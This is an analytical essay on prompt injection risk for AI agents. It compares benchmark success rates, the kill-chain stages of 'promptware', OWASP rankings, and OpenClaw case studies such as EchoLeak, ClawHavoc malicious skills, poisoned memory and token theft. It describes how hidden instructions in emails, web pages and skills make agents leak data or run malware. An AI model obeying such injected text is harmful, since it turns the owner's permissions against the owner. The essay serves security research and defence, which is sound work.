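Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in. Pasted text is part of the user's message and carries the user's role label, so there is less reason for a model to treat it as untrusted, even if an attacker tricked the user into copying it.

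Smaller models also matter because many owners choose them to save money. In October 2026, Pogorelec reported progress for Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

OpenAI publishes a robustness score, for which higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, from October 2026, scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 2.87% of the indirect ones succeeded. This figure can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 5's 0.2%, because the two models faced different attacks, and harder attacks produce a worse result for an equally good model.

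If a test is so easy that every model scores close to the maximum, it can't show which model is better or whether a new version has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses before release.

An attack success rate of zero depends heavily on the test. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and uses attacks modelled on real-world ones. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

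Comparisons are safest between models that faced the same attacks, with the same number of tries, definition of success and safeguards. The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the newer benchmark meet this standard. The results for the Arena's 13 models come fairly close, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and most models faced a similar number of people, though not the same attacks. Comparing rates from different companies' system cards is almost useless.

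### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

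P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the Arena's rate for Claude Opus 4.5, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (p = 0.005). The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

However, it is doubtful that repeated attempts are independent. The table checks this by comparing the formula with measured rates from some of the published results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are from the tests described above.

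| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
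| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, overestimates the risk every time, and the error is largest for long series of attempts. For Opus 4.6, it predicts a 78.6% chance of success by the eighth attempt, but in the tests it took 200 attempts to reach that rate.

This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 1% of the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, the same as before. But after 200 attempts on a single task, the chance of at least one success is 87% if the task is vulnerable and zero if it is immune. The average is 43%, compared with 63% if all tasks were equally vulnerable, and it would stay below 50% however many attempts were made. The Arena shows the same pattern. Participants made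 about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Their attempts were not spread evenly, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Learning, by contrast, raises the attacker's chances. If an attacker's success rate starts at 0.5% per attempt but rises to 2% after 50 failures, the chance of getting through within 200 attempts is 96%. A person emailing the home assistant would learn more slowly than the Arena's participants, since the assistant may never reply, and a run of strange emails might alert the owner. But an attacker can also practise on another copy of the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model that each had originally beaten, at least half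 worked again. The success rate of a tested attack could therefore be closer to 50% than to 0.5%, if the owner's setup resembles the one used for practice.

The formula also gives only the chance that an attacker will ever get through to a particular target. A criminal who sends the same email to 200 owners may not care which of them becomes a victim. At a success rate of 0.5%, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence affects how the successes cluster. If all 200 owners use the same model with the same settings, the email may fail everywhere or work on a large share of them.

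### What a low rate can and cannot justify

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection, which supports the view that it is one route of attack among many. An attacker facing an assistant that resists 99.8% of single attempts might do better to look for a stolen token, which works every time until the owner cancels it. But single-attempt tests don't show that the success rate would stay at 0.2% against an attacker who studies the assistant and adapts.

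People who consider prompt injection the central risk can cite that same uncertainty, along with the 12 defences that looked nearly perfect until someone tested them with more thorough attacks. But a test's success rate doesn't measure how many people are attempting attacks. If the home assistant receives one hostile email a year, even Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the Arena would mean about one hidden success every 12 years.

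A low success rate also doesn't rule out an attack the way a technical restriction can. If the invoice skill runs in a sandbox with no network connection, it cannot send the owner's files to a stranger, however the invoices are worded and however many arrive. Sandboxes have flaws too, but an engineer who finds one can usually fix it permanently. Training a model against an attack makes similar attacks less likely to work, but nobody can predict which other wordings will still succeed. The owner might reasonably let a model with a 0.2% attack success rate sort the mail, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but not give it the bank account password.

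## The case for putting prompt injection at the centre

The argument for designing an agent platform around prompt injection has four premises:

1. Any agent that reads outside content is exposed, even if only its owner can message it.
2. A misled agent acts with its owner's permissions, so every permission becomes usable by whoever wrote the text.
3. An injection is often the first step towards the agent's memory, its tools and other agents.
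4. Nobody has found a complete fix.

If all four are true, an attacker can use prompt injection against almost any agent and gain a great deal, and no update will permanently prevent it. A designer who accepts this will decide what the agent may read and do by considering what happens when an injection succeeds.

### Exposure without a message

The home assistant ignores chat messages from people its owner hasn't approved, but it still reads the roofer's email. Dehghantanha compares what attackers need for each route into an agent. Injection requires the least, since an attacker only has to supply some input or publish something the agent might read. Poisoning a company's document collection requires a way to change it. Abusing a cloud service depends on a token with overly broad permissions, and a supply-chain attack depends on a component that the platform already trusts.

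*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a website's contributors, as well as its owner, can embed hostile instructions in its pages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations that hid instructions in images and audio. It also describes GeminiJack, a December 2025 attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise in which the attacker only had to share a document or a calendar invitation with the victim. A single hostile page can affect every user whose assistant fetches it, so the attacker's work doesn't grow with the number of victims.

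This premise about reach holds for nearly every useful agent, but the odds of a successful attack are a separate matter, and they are now below 1% per attempt for the best models in some tests. Exposure also varies a lot. A coding agent that works only on files its owner wrote processes much less untrusted input than an assistant that reads all incoming mail.

### Borrowed permissions

If the home assistant obeys the stranger's email, the stranger can use it to open the owner's files and send messages from the owner's accounts, which the stranger could not do directly. Brodt and colleagues conclude that the worst possible outcome depends on what the application can do. In the cases they collected, researchers used injections to leak company data, operate devices in a home and run programs on the victim's computer. They consider running programs the most severe outcome, because the attacker's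 program can start a conventional break-in that no longer needs the model.

"Every permission" is an overstatement, because the model may refuse and an attacker may not know which tools it has. Some harms also require several permissions at once. Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists three conditions for stealing data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an assistant can read and delete mail but can't send anything, an attacker could use it to delete the owner's mail but not to leak it.

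An agent's broad permissions increase the potential harm from other attacks as well as prompt injection. A stolen token or a malicious skill can also give an attacker the owner's permissions, without fooling a model. Broad permissions are therefore a weak reason to rank prompt injection first, though the harm they enable is a good reason to narrow them.

### What comes after the injection

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack so that defenders can look for places to stop it. Brodt and colleagues, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, propose one for attacks that start with a prompt. They argue that such attacks have come to resemble malware and call them "promptware". They apply the chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many cases included each stage, based on their case-by-case listing.

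| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile content reaches the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The content gets the model past a restriction | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what it can reach, which guides the next steps | 1 |
| Persistence | The hostile content survives beyond a single response | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new orders later | 2 |
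| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Action on the objective | The attacker gets the intended result | 36 |

The abstract reports at least 21 cases with four or more stages, while the introduction reports at least 15. The listing contains 22, and nine of those went through five stages, the most of any case.

Attack chains have become longer. The three cases from 2023 had two or three stages each. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spread between email assistants by getting each one to copy the hostile text into its outgoing mail. In another demonstration that October, an instruction planted in ChatGPT's long-term memory made it keep checking a web page for new instructions. Part of the trend is probably due to changes in the products. An attacker can't continue past the first response if a chatbot has no memory and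 can't send messages, but by 2025 many assistants had both capabilities.

Only six of the 17 persistence cases are clear examples of injection leading to memory. In those six, the hostile text reached what Brodt and colleagues class as the application's own long-term memory, where it affects every later session. In nine others, the text stayed where the attacker had put it, such as in an email or a shared document, and could take effect whenever the assistant fetched it again. The remaining two used a code repository and a single continuing session. In the home assistant, the platform would copy a bad note in memory into every prompt, whereas the owner could delete a bad email.

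A bigger problem is that Brodt and colleagues define promptware as attacks that begin with a prompt and explicitly exclude conventional software exploits, so injection had to come first in all 36 of their cases. The collection shows that an injection can lead to memory, tools and other agents, but not how often attackers reach them by another route. The home assistant's invoice skill, for instance, might be able to edit the notes file directly.

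Dehghantanha's survey has a similar implication. It divides attackers' goals into outcomes, such as theft and fraud, and enablers, which give the attacker more leverage for a later step. Injection can serve either goal, by leaking data at once or by gaining access that makes another attack possible. But the survey lists poisoned memory, broad tokens and tampered components separately, each with its own preconditions, and it classifies an injection by itself as lasting only for the session.

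Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* calls injection the "universal joint" of agent attacks. It reports that OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, connects injection to six of the ten categories in its list for agents. This is good evidence that injection combines easily with other weaknesses. But a category can involve several causes, and excessive permissions might be connected to just as many categories.

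Brodt and colleagues want defences at every stage of the chain rather than a concentration on injection, and they complain that researchers have paid too much attention to the first two stages. An injection that gets in does less harm if the platform checks what enters memory or restricts which other programs the agent can use. These measures would also stop some attacks that don't start with injection.

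### No permanent repair

The fourth premise has the widest support, because models read instructions and data in the same stream and no known training method guarantees that they will tell the two apart. Google's security staff work on the same assumption. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

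Prompt injection has no permanent cure, whereas a vendor can usually repair a single software flaw for good. Stolen passwords and careless settings have no permanent cure either, but they differ from injection in recovery. An owner who discovers a stolen token can cancel it, which ends that theft. If the owner discovers an injected email, they can delete it and clean up the agent's notes, but the model will be just as easy to fool with the next one.

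### OWASP's rankings

Supporters of the argument often cite OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the third edition, published on 4 August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, as the previous two did.

The 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10 was the first edition to check expert opinion against incident records. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a practitioner vote carried three-quarters of the weight, and the other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone.

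OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks end up in public records. That may well be right, but a low count can't confirm it, since the count would also be low if few people were attempting injection. Companies also work hard to protect passwords and patch software, so the counts for other risks might need the same correction. To test the explanation, OWASP would need figures for the attacks that defences stopped.

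Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused real harm. His claim about the incident data is too strong, because vulnerability databases mainly record reported flaws, many of which never hurt anyone. The ranking therefore combines practitioners' worries with reports of flaws, and neither measures how many people were harmed.

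The vote and the data matched much more closely on some other risks. Both supported placing sensitive information disclosure, the leak of confidential data, second on the list. Excessive agency, which covers applications with more tools, permissions or autonomy than they need, rose from sixth to third. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the record match most clearly on this risk. He concludes that companies should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach.

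OWASP published a separate list for agents on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows "Agent Goal Hijack" as the first entry. This entry is broader than prompt injection. The definition LatticeFlow AI uses also includes redirecting an agent through deceptive tool outputs, malicious files, forged messages between agents or poisoned data. Many of these would be injections in the sense used here, because they place unwanted instructions in the model's input. But poisoned data, such as the false invoice with somebody else's bank account, may contain no instructions. Agent Goal Hijack's first place supports the view that misleading an agent is the chief danger, but it is weaker evidence that hidden instructions are the main way to do it.

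### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

The evidence from outside the laboratory consists of demonstrations by researchers, hostile text on live websites, and confirmed losses. Security companies often call all three "real-world incidents", although these kinds of evidence support very different conclusions.

Nearly all of the 36 cases in Brodt and colleagues' collection are demonstrations, many of them against widely used products. The best known is EchoLeak, from June 2025, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing hostile text. When Copilot later retrieved the email to help answer a question, that text entered the prompt alongside the company's own information, and Copilot could then leak the information to the attacker. The victim did not have to click on anything. The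 flaw received an official identifier, CVE-2025-32711, which security engineers use to track it.

EchoLeak is strong evidence for the first two premises, because it let an outsider who could only send an email use an employee's access to company files. It also shows why demonstrations should be distinguished from real incidents. Cycode writes that OWASP's list for agents is built from real incidents and gives EchoLeak as an example, but a demonstration shows only that an attack was possible and doesn't establish that a criminal used it.

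In July 2026, four research teams disclosed attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the attacks share one underlying flaw. At least one of the four was not a prompt injection, because the attacker supplied no hostile instructions for the model to read. Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, started some built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the click was genuine. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Anthropic could fix the problem with a conventional check on the click. The case still supports the premise about borrowed permissions, and Manifold rated the flaw more severe for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

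Attempts on live websites are harder to count. Google searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, for injections. The archive adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the many false alarms. Much of the suspicious text came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

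Few of the remaining cases were attempts at theft. SecurityWeek lists harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to improve a site's search ranking and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. A small number of pages contained instructions for an agent to send out data, such as the files that hold a computer's login keys. But Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using methods researchers published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's view that this suggests attackers have not yet used the research at scale.

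Google searched for known patterns, so its scan would tend to miss the most skilful attackers, who would write something new. The scan also left out social media, and no web archive contains the private emails and shared documents through which an attacker could reach the home assistant.

Other companies have found more deliberate crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented. One used a site posing as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other used a site impersonating a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, then added instructions that human visitors would not see. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported its first case of hidden text meant to get an advertisement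 past an automated reviewer. The companies' figures can't be added together because each company counted different things. They also count pages that carry hostile text, which doesn't show whether any agent obeyed it.

Confirmed losses are the smallest group. Only one of Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases ended with a transfer of funds. In that case, in November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to talk the agent out of its money. The case shows that words alone can make an agent release real money, but the winner typed to Freysa directly, so it isn't evidence about the kind of indirect injection that most worries the owner of a home assistant.

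Other losses may have gone unnoticed or unreported. When a misled assistant forwards a document, its log may look much like the log of an ordinary task, and companies have little reason to publicise a theft. Still, the three groups together suggest that OWASP's "defense effect" doesn't fully explain the low incident count. If strong defences were the whole reason, there should be many serious attempts and few successes, but Google found few serious attempts, at least on the public web.

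### What researchers choose to study

Published research might also make injection look more important than it is. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security published between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 36 were on prompt injection, 3 on memory poisoning, 3 on code injection and 2 on sandbox escape.

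Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience. A researcher can study prompt injection with little more than paid access to a model, and ready-made test sets have existed for years. Studying sandbox escape requires building a complete agent with realistic tools and a place to run code. Hossain and colleagues stress that the number of papers on a type of attack does not measure how dangerous it is, and they rate code injection and sandbox escape as more severe than prompt injection.

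Their review has its own bias, because "prompt injection" was one of its search terms, which would have favoured papers on that topic. The search could also have missed papers on sandbox escapes that never mention agents, even if agents depend on that kind of sandbox. The severity ratings are based on the worst cases described in the literature, so they cannot show what happens most often. The review makes a good case for ignoring the number of papers when ranking risks, but it does not establish the opposite ranking.

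Those who put injection at the centre can reply that attackers also prefer convenient methods. If a graduate student can attack an agent using only text, so can a criminal, and fewer people will try an attack that takes months to set up. On this view, real attacks will concentrate on injection for the same reason the research does, so the 36 papers are a rough forecast of what attackers will do.

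The reply is somewhat persuasive. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a criminal who sends enough of them could profit even if they fool very few assistants.

But criminals have to do more than researchers, who are finished once the model does the wrong thing on a test account. A criminal also needs a victim whose agent has something worth taking, a way to get it out, and a way to turn it into money before anyone notices. A criminal who can already buy a working password may find that easier than searching for an assistant that will obey an email. Google's scan suggests that, so far, people who plant hidden text on websites mostly use it for pranks and search rankings, though the two campaigns Zscaler found show that some criminals now think agents are worth attacking. Agents could quickly become more attractive targets as more people give them access to their money, because the possible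 gain would rise while the effort stayed about the same.

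## Harm that needs no prompt injection

A criminal who has the password to the owner's email has no reason to fool the assistant. Other attacks on agents also work without prompt injection if the same harm could happen without the injected text, while everything else, including what the attacker can reach and how the owner has set up the platform, stays the same. If those conditions could change, nearly every harm would qualify, because the attacker could, for example, steal the computer.

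The answers fall into three groups: injection is not needed, injection is one of several routes, or injection is needed. As before, a false invoice with no instructions in it does not count as injected text.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws and attack techniques, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026. Researchers, not criminals, carried out all four. The last column shows the result of the test for each case.

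| Date | What the researchers showed | Without the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control panels open to the internet gave away stored credentials, and orders typed into a panel's chat gave full control of the container it ran in | Not needed for the credentials; one of several routes to the container |
| 26 January | A skill with a hidden prompt ran code on the user's computer | One of several routes, because a skill can also carry the code itself |
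| 1 February | A link made the owner's browser hand over a login token | Not needed |
| 3 February | A web page gave the model hostile instructions, which then found their way into later prompts | Needed |

Only one of the four attacks, that of 3 February, depends on injected text. MITRE chose cases that security researchers were already discussing, so one in four is not an estimate of how often attacks need injection.

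### A link that gave away the login token

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, passes messages between the chat services, the model and the tools. The owner manages it through a control panel, which stores a login token for the gateway. In early versions, a link could set which gateway the panel connected to. The panel connected and sent the token as soon as the page loaded, without checking the address or asking the owner.

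This flaw is CVE-2026-25253. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, an attacker who received the token could connect to the owner's gateway, change settings such as the sandbox, and run programs on the owner's computer. The security company that found the flaw points out, in depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, that each step in the panel's code was safe on its own. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running programs on someone else's computer.)

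The attacker sends only a link, and the attack exploits a failed boundary between the web page the owner opens and the panel they are logged in to. It needs no prompt injection because the model reads nothing at any stage. Keeping the panel off the internet would not have prevented the attack, because the owner's own browser makes the connection.

MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. In that record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept) on 3 February, meaning that a demonstration existed but CISA had no evidence of real attacks. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. The flaw was easy to exploit, but neither source names a victim.

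OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which asks the owner to confirm any new gateway address. The fix protects only owners who install it, and *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* counted more than 17,500 internet-facing installations that were vulnerable to the flaw.

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories by the part of the platform each one concerns. Researchers filed these advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

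| Part of the platform | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

The 2.3% doesn't measure prompt injection's share of the problem, partly because a model's general readiness to follow hostile text is not a bug in OpenClaw's code, so few people would file an advisory about it. OpenClaw also has its own rules on which reports count as vulnerabilities.

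Many of the other flaws also do harm only once something has made the model request a harmful command. OpenClaw checks each command against a list of permitted ones, and Suwansathit and colleagues describe several ways of writing a forbidden command that get past this check. To use such a flaw against the home assistant, an attacker would still have to make the model request the command. An email containing injected instructions, a malicious skill, or a stranger who had slipped past the sender check could do that. Injection is therefore one of several ways to exploit these 77 flaws, or at least most of them.

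A later advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), describes an even less clear-cut flaw, in which the platform could send the gateway's credentials to a certain kind of address on the owner's own computer if the model chose that address. An injection could cause that choice, but the model might also make it by mistake. To steal the credentials, an attacker would presumably need a program already listening on the same machine.

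### Panels on the open internet

Some owners opened the control panel to connections from other computers, often so they could reach the assistant from elsewhere, but this let everybody else reach the panel too. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

Anyone who gets into such a panel can read the settings, copy stored keys and loosen restrictions without going through the model, so they don't need prompt injection. But Censys found that most of the installations it could see still required a token, so it was mainly counting login pages.

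Other companies' totals are higher. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight, Cruz observed more than 30,000 installations between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, those 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so the total from even a single scan depends on whether one counts installations or addresses.

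The figures differ even more when other writers repeat them. longform.social compares SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 with Censys's figure of 63,070 on 31 March and reports a fall of about 53%. The two companies may have used different methods, so some of that fall could be an artefact. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 from secondary reports.

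SecurityScorecard also judged that 12,812 of the installations in its first count, about a third, were open to remote code execution. That is a stronger finding than a visible login page, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked those machines. The company also linked 549 installations to earlier breach activity, though this doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

### Stored keys

OpenClaw often stored the owner's login credentials in unencrypted files. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) lists tokens, keys and pairing credentials that the platform stored this way. Any person or program able to read the owner's files could copy them.

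One flaw of this kind involves Nostr, a messaging protocol in which users prove their identity with a private signing key. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41385* (2026), versions of the platform before 2026.3.31 stored that key in plain text, and a request for the platform's settings could reveal it, though the platform was supposed to hide it. Anyone with the key could post as its owner. CISA recorded no known exploitation.

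An attacker might use prompt injection to persuade the assistant to email out a key, but keys can also be stolen in other ways. Once the thief has the key, they no longer need the assistant. Better resistance to hostile text would therefore block only one of the ways keys are lost.

### Strangers the assistant takes for friends

The owner can switch off OpenClaw's check on unknown senders. Huang rates that setting as critical because anyone could then write to the assistant. With the check on, a stranger is unlikely to guess an approval code, since there are about 500 billion possibilities. For a while, impersonating someone the owner had already approved was much easier.

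In Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, each user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change freely. OpenClaw accepted either as proof of identity. If the owner had approved "alice", any user who changed their display name to "alice" could give the assistant orders. On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can then claim. One of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that approval by username worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to check that OpenClaw blocks messages from senders approved only by username.

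Suwansathit and colleagues found this same error in 13 of 35 early advisories on the chat channels. In ten others, OpenClaw failed to verify that a message came from the chat service it appeared to come from. They blame the way the project grew. Each of the connections to 15 services had its own identity check, and developers repeatedly used the readable name instead of the permanent number.

This attack needs injection, because the stranger has to send an instruction the owner does not want and the assistant has to carry it out. But even a model that perfectly distinguished between speakers would fail, because the platform labels the stranger's words as Alice's. The fix was to delete a few lines of ordinary code. A stranger who only wants to run up the owner's bill doesn't need injection, because flooding the assistant with messages works whatever they contain.

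### The malicious skill

A skill contains both code and written instructions, so it can attack the computer, the model or both. When the owner installs one, it moves from a public marketplace into a part of the platform that the model trusts. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw gave a skill's text the same authority as the owner's instructions. Nothing checked that the files matched what the author had published, and no sandbox separated the skill from the part of the platform that runs commands.

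The best-known campaign was discovered within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of them malicious and traced 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and similar tools. Their documentation included a step to install another program first, which was malware. On Macs, Koi identified it as Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Its makers rent it to criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month.

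Prompt injection was one of several routes for ClawHavoc, depending on who followed the documentation. If the agent read it and installed the program, the written instruction worked through the model, but if the owner installed the program by hand, the attack was an old trick played on a person. Suwansathit and colleagues studied an intermediate case, a fake Yahoo Finance skill whose instruction the agent passed on to its owner. Their abstract describes the attack as running entirely within the model's context, but in their step-by-step account the user runs the command.

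Of the six skills outside the campaign, two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor hidden in the middle that opened during an ordinary search. Another claimed to report the weather but sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address. These three needed no prompt injection, so they would have done the same harm even if the model ignored every malicious instruction.

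Two other skills on ClawHub needed injection, because they were nearly all text. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes how that text redefined what the agent was, so that promoting a platform, collecting prompts and spreading the skill seemed to be part of its job.

Most malicious skills seem to combine malicious code with prompt injection. In *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Snyk's detectors found malicious code in all 76 and prompt injection in 91%. The researchers think the combination works well because the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would reject.

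These figures don't show how many of the attacks would have worked without the hostile text, although the 100% seems to favour those who see malicious skills as a conventional software problem, and the 91% those who see injection everywhere. The text is unnecessary if a skill's code runs as soon as somebody uses it, but essential if the skill relies on the agent to fetch the malware. To count the attacks that needed the text, someone would have to run all 76 skills with and without their instructions, and the Snyk report describes no such experiment.

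Later counts of malicious skills vary so much that they are hard to treat as measurements of the same thing. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 among the 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April, just under 1%. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 across seven marketplaces, and nine in ten of these stole data. It found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that already claimed to screen for them. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an earlier study that confirmed only 157 among 98,380 skills.

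Part of the explanation is that a few publishers uploaded most of the malicious skills. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, two publishers accounted for 88% of them, and ClawHub had removed all of those two publishers' malicious skills by mid-July. Koi's first audit found a rate of about 12% because it took place during a large campaign, when the marketplace was small. The researchers also disagree about what to count. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted renamed copies as separate skills. Their count of 76 is a minimum because they did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged.

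Download figures also don't measure how many people lost anything. In the demonstration of 26 January, researchers pushed a skill's download count past 4,000 within an hour, and MITRE reports that weaknesses in the marketplace's interface helped create the false impression that the skill was trusted. Even people who really download a skill may never use it.

A skill can also become malicious after installation. Some skills fetch instructions from a website every few hours, so a reviewer who reads the published files learns little about what the agent will do later. Snyk's example is a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Snyk estimates that the site's operator could use the skill to take over the agents of 1.5 million users, but does not accuse the operator of doing so.

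Tool servers, which let an agent use tools running on somebody else's computer, raise the same problem. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical security scanner that gives accurate results until the agent's owner trusts it, then returns hostile instructions. That attack fails without the instructions. But the scanner also receives the owner's code, and its operator could secretly keep a copy without sending the model any instructions.

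### Poisoned memory

MITRE found that OpenClaw's memory stored text from the web, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry date. Skills could also write to memory directly.

Whether poisoned memory needs injection depends on what the planted note contains. Suppose somebody plants a note telling the assistant to forward all invoices to an outside address. The note is injected text, and the harm depends on it, even if a skill's code wrote it to the file without tricking a model. If the note instead gives the wrong bank account for the roofer, no injection is needed, because the note contains no instruction and the assistant pays the wrong person while doing exactly what its owner asked. Huang also describes this kind of risk, in which planted entries make the model recall false information in later conversations.

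MITRE lists memory poisoning as "demonstrated" and the compromise of agents through third-party skills as "realized", its term for techniques that real attackers have used. Attackers may not need to poison an agent's memory to affect later sessions. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, after one use, made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the owner never used the skill again.

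### Permissions nobody needed to grant

Giving an agent more permissions than its task requires increases the harm from every attack route and from the agent's own mistakes, even though it doesn't by itself let an attacker in. MITRE describes single OpenClaw agents that could access every file, the stored credentials and the network, and needed no approval to delete files or send data out.

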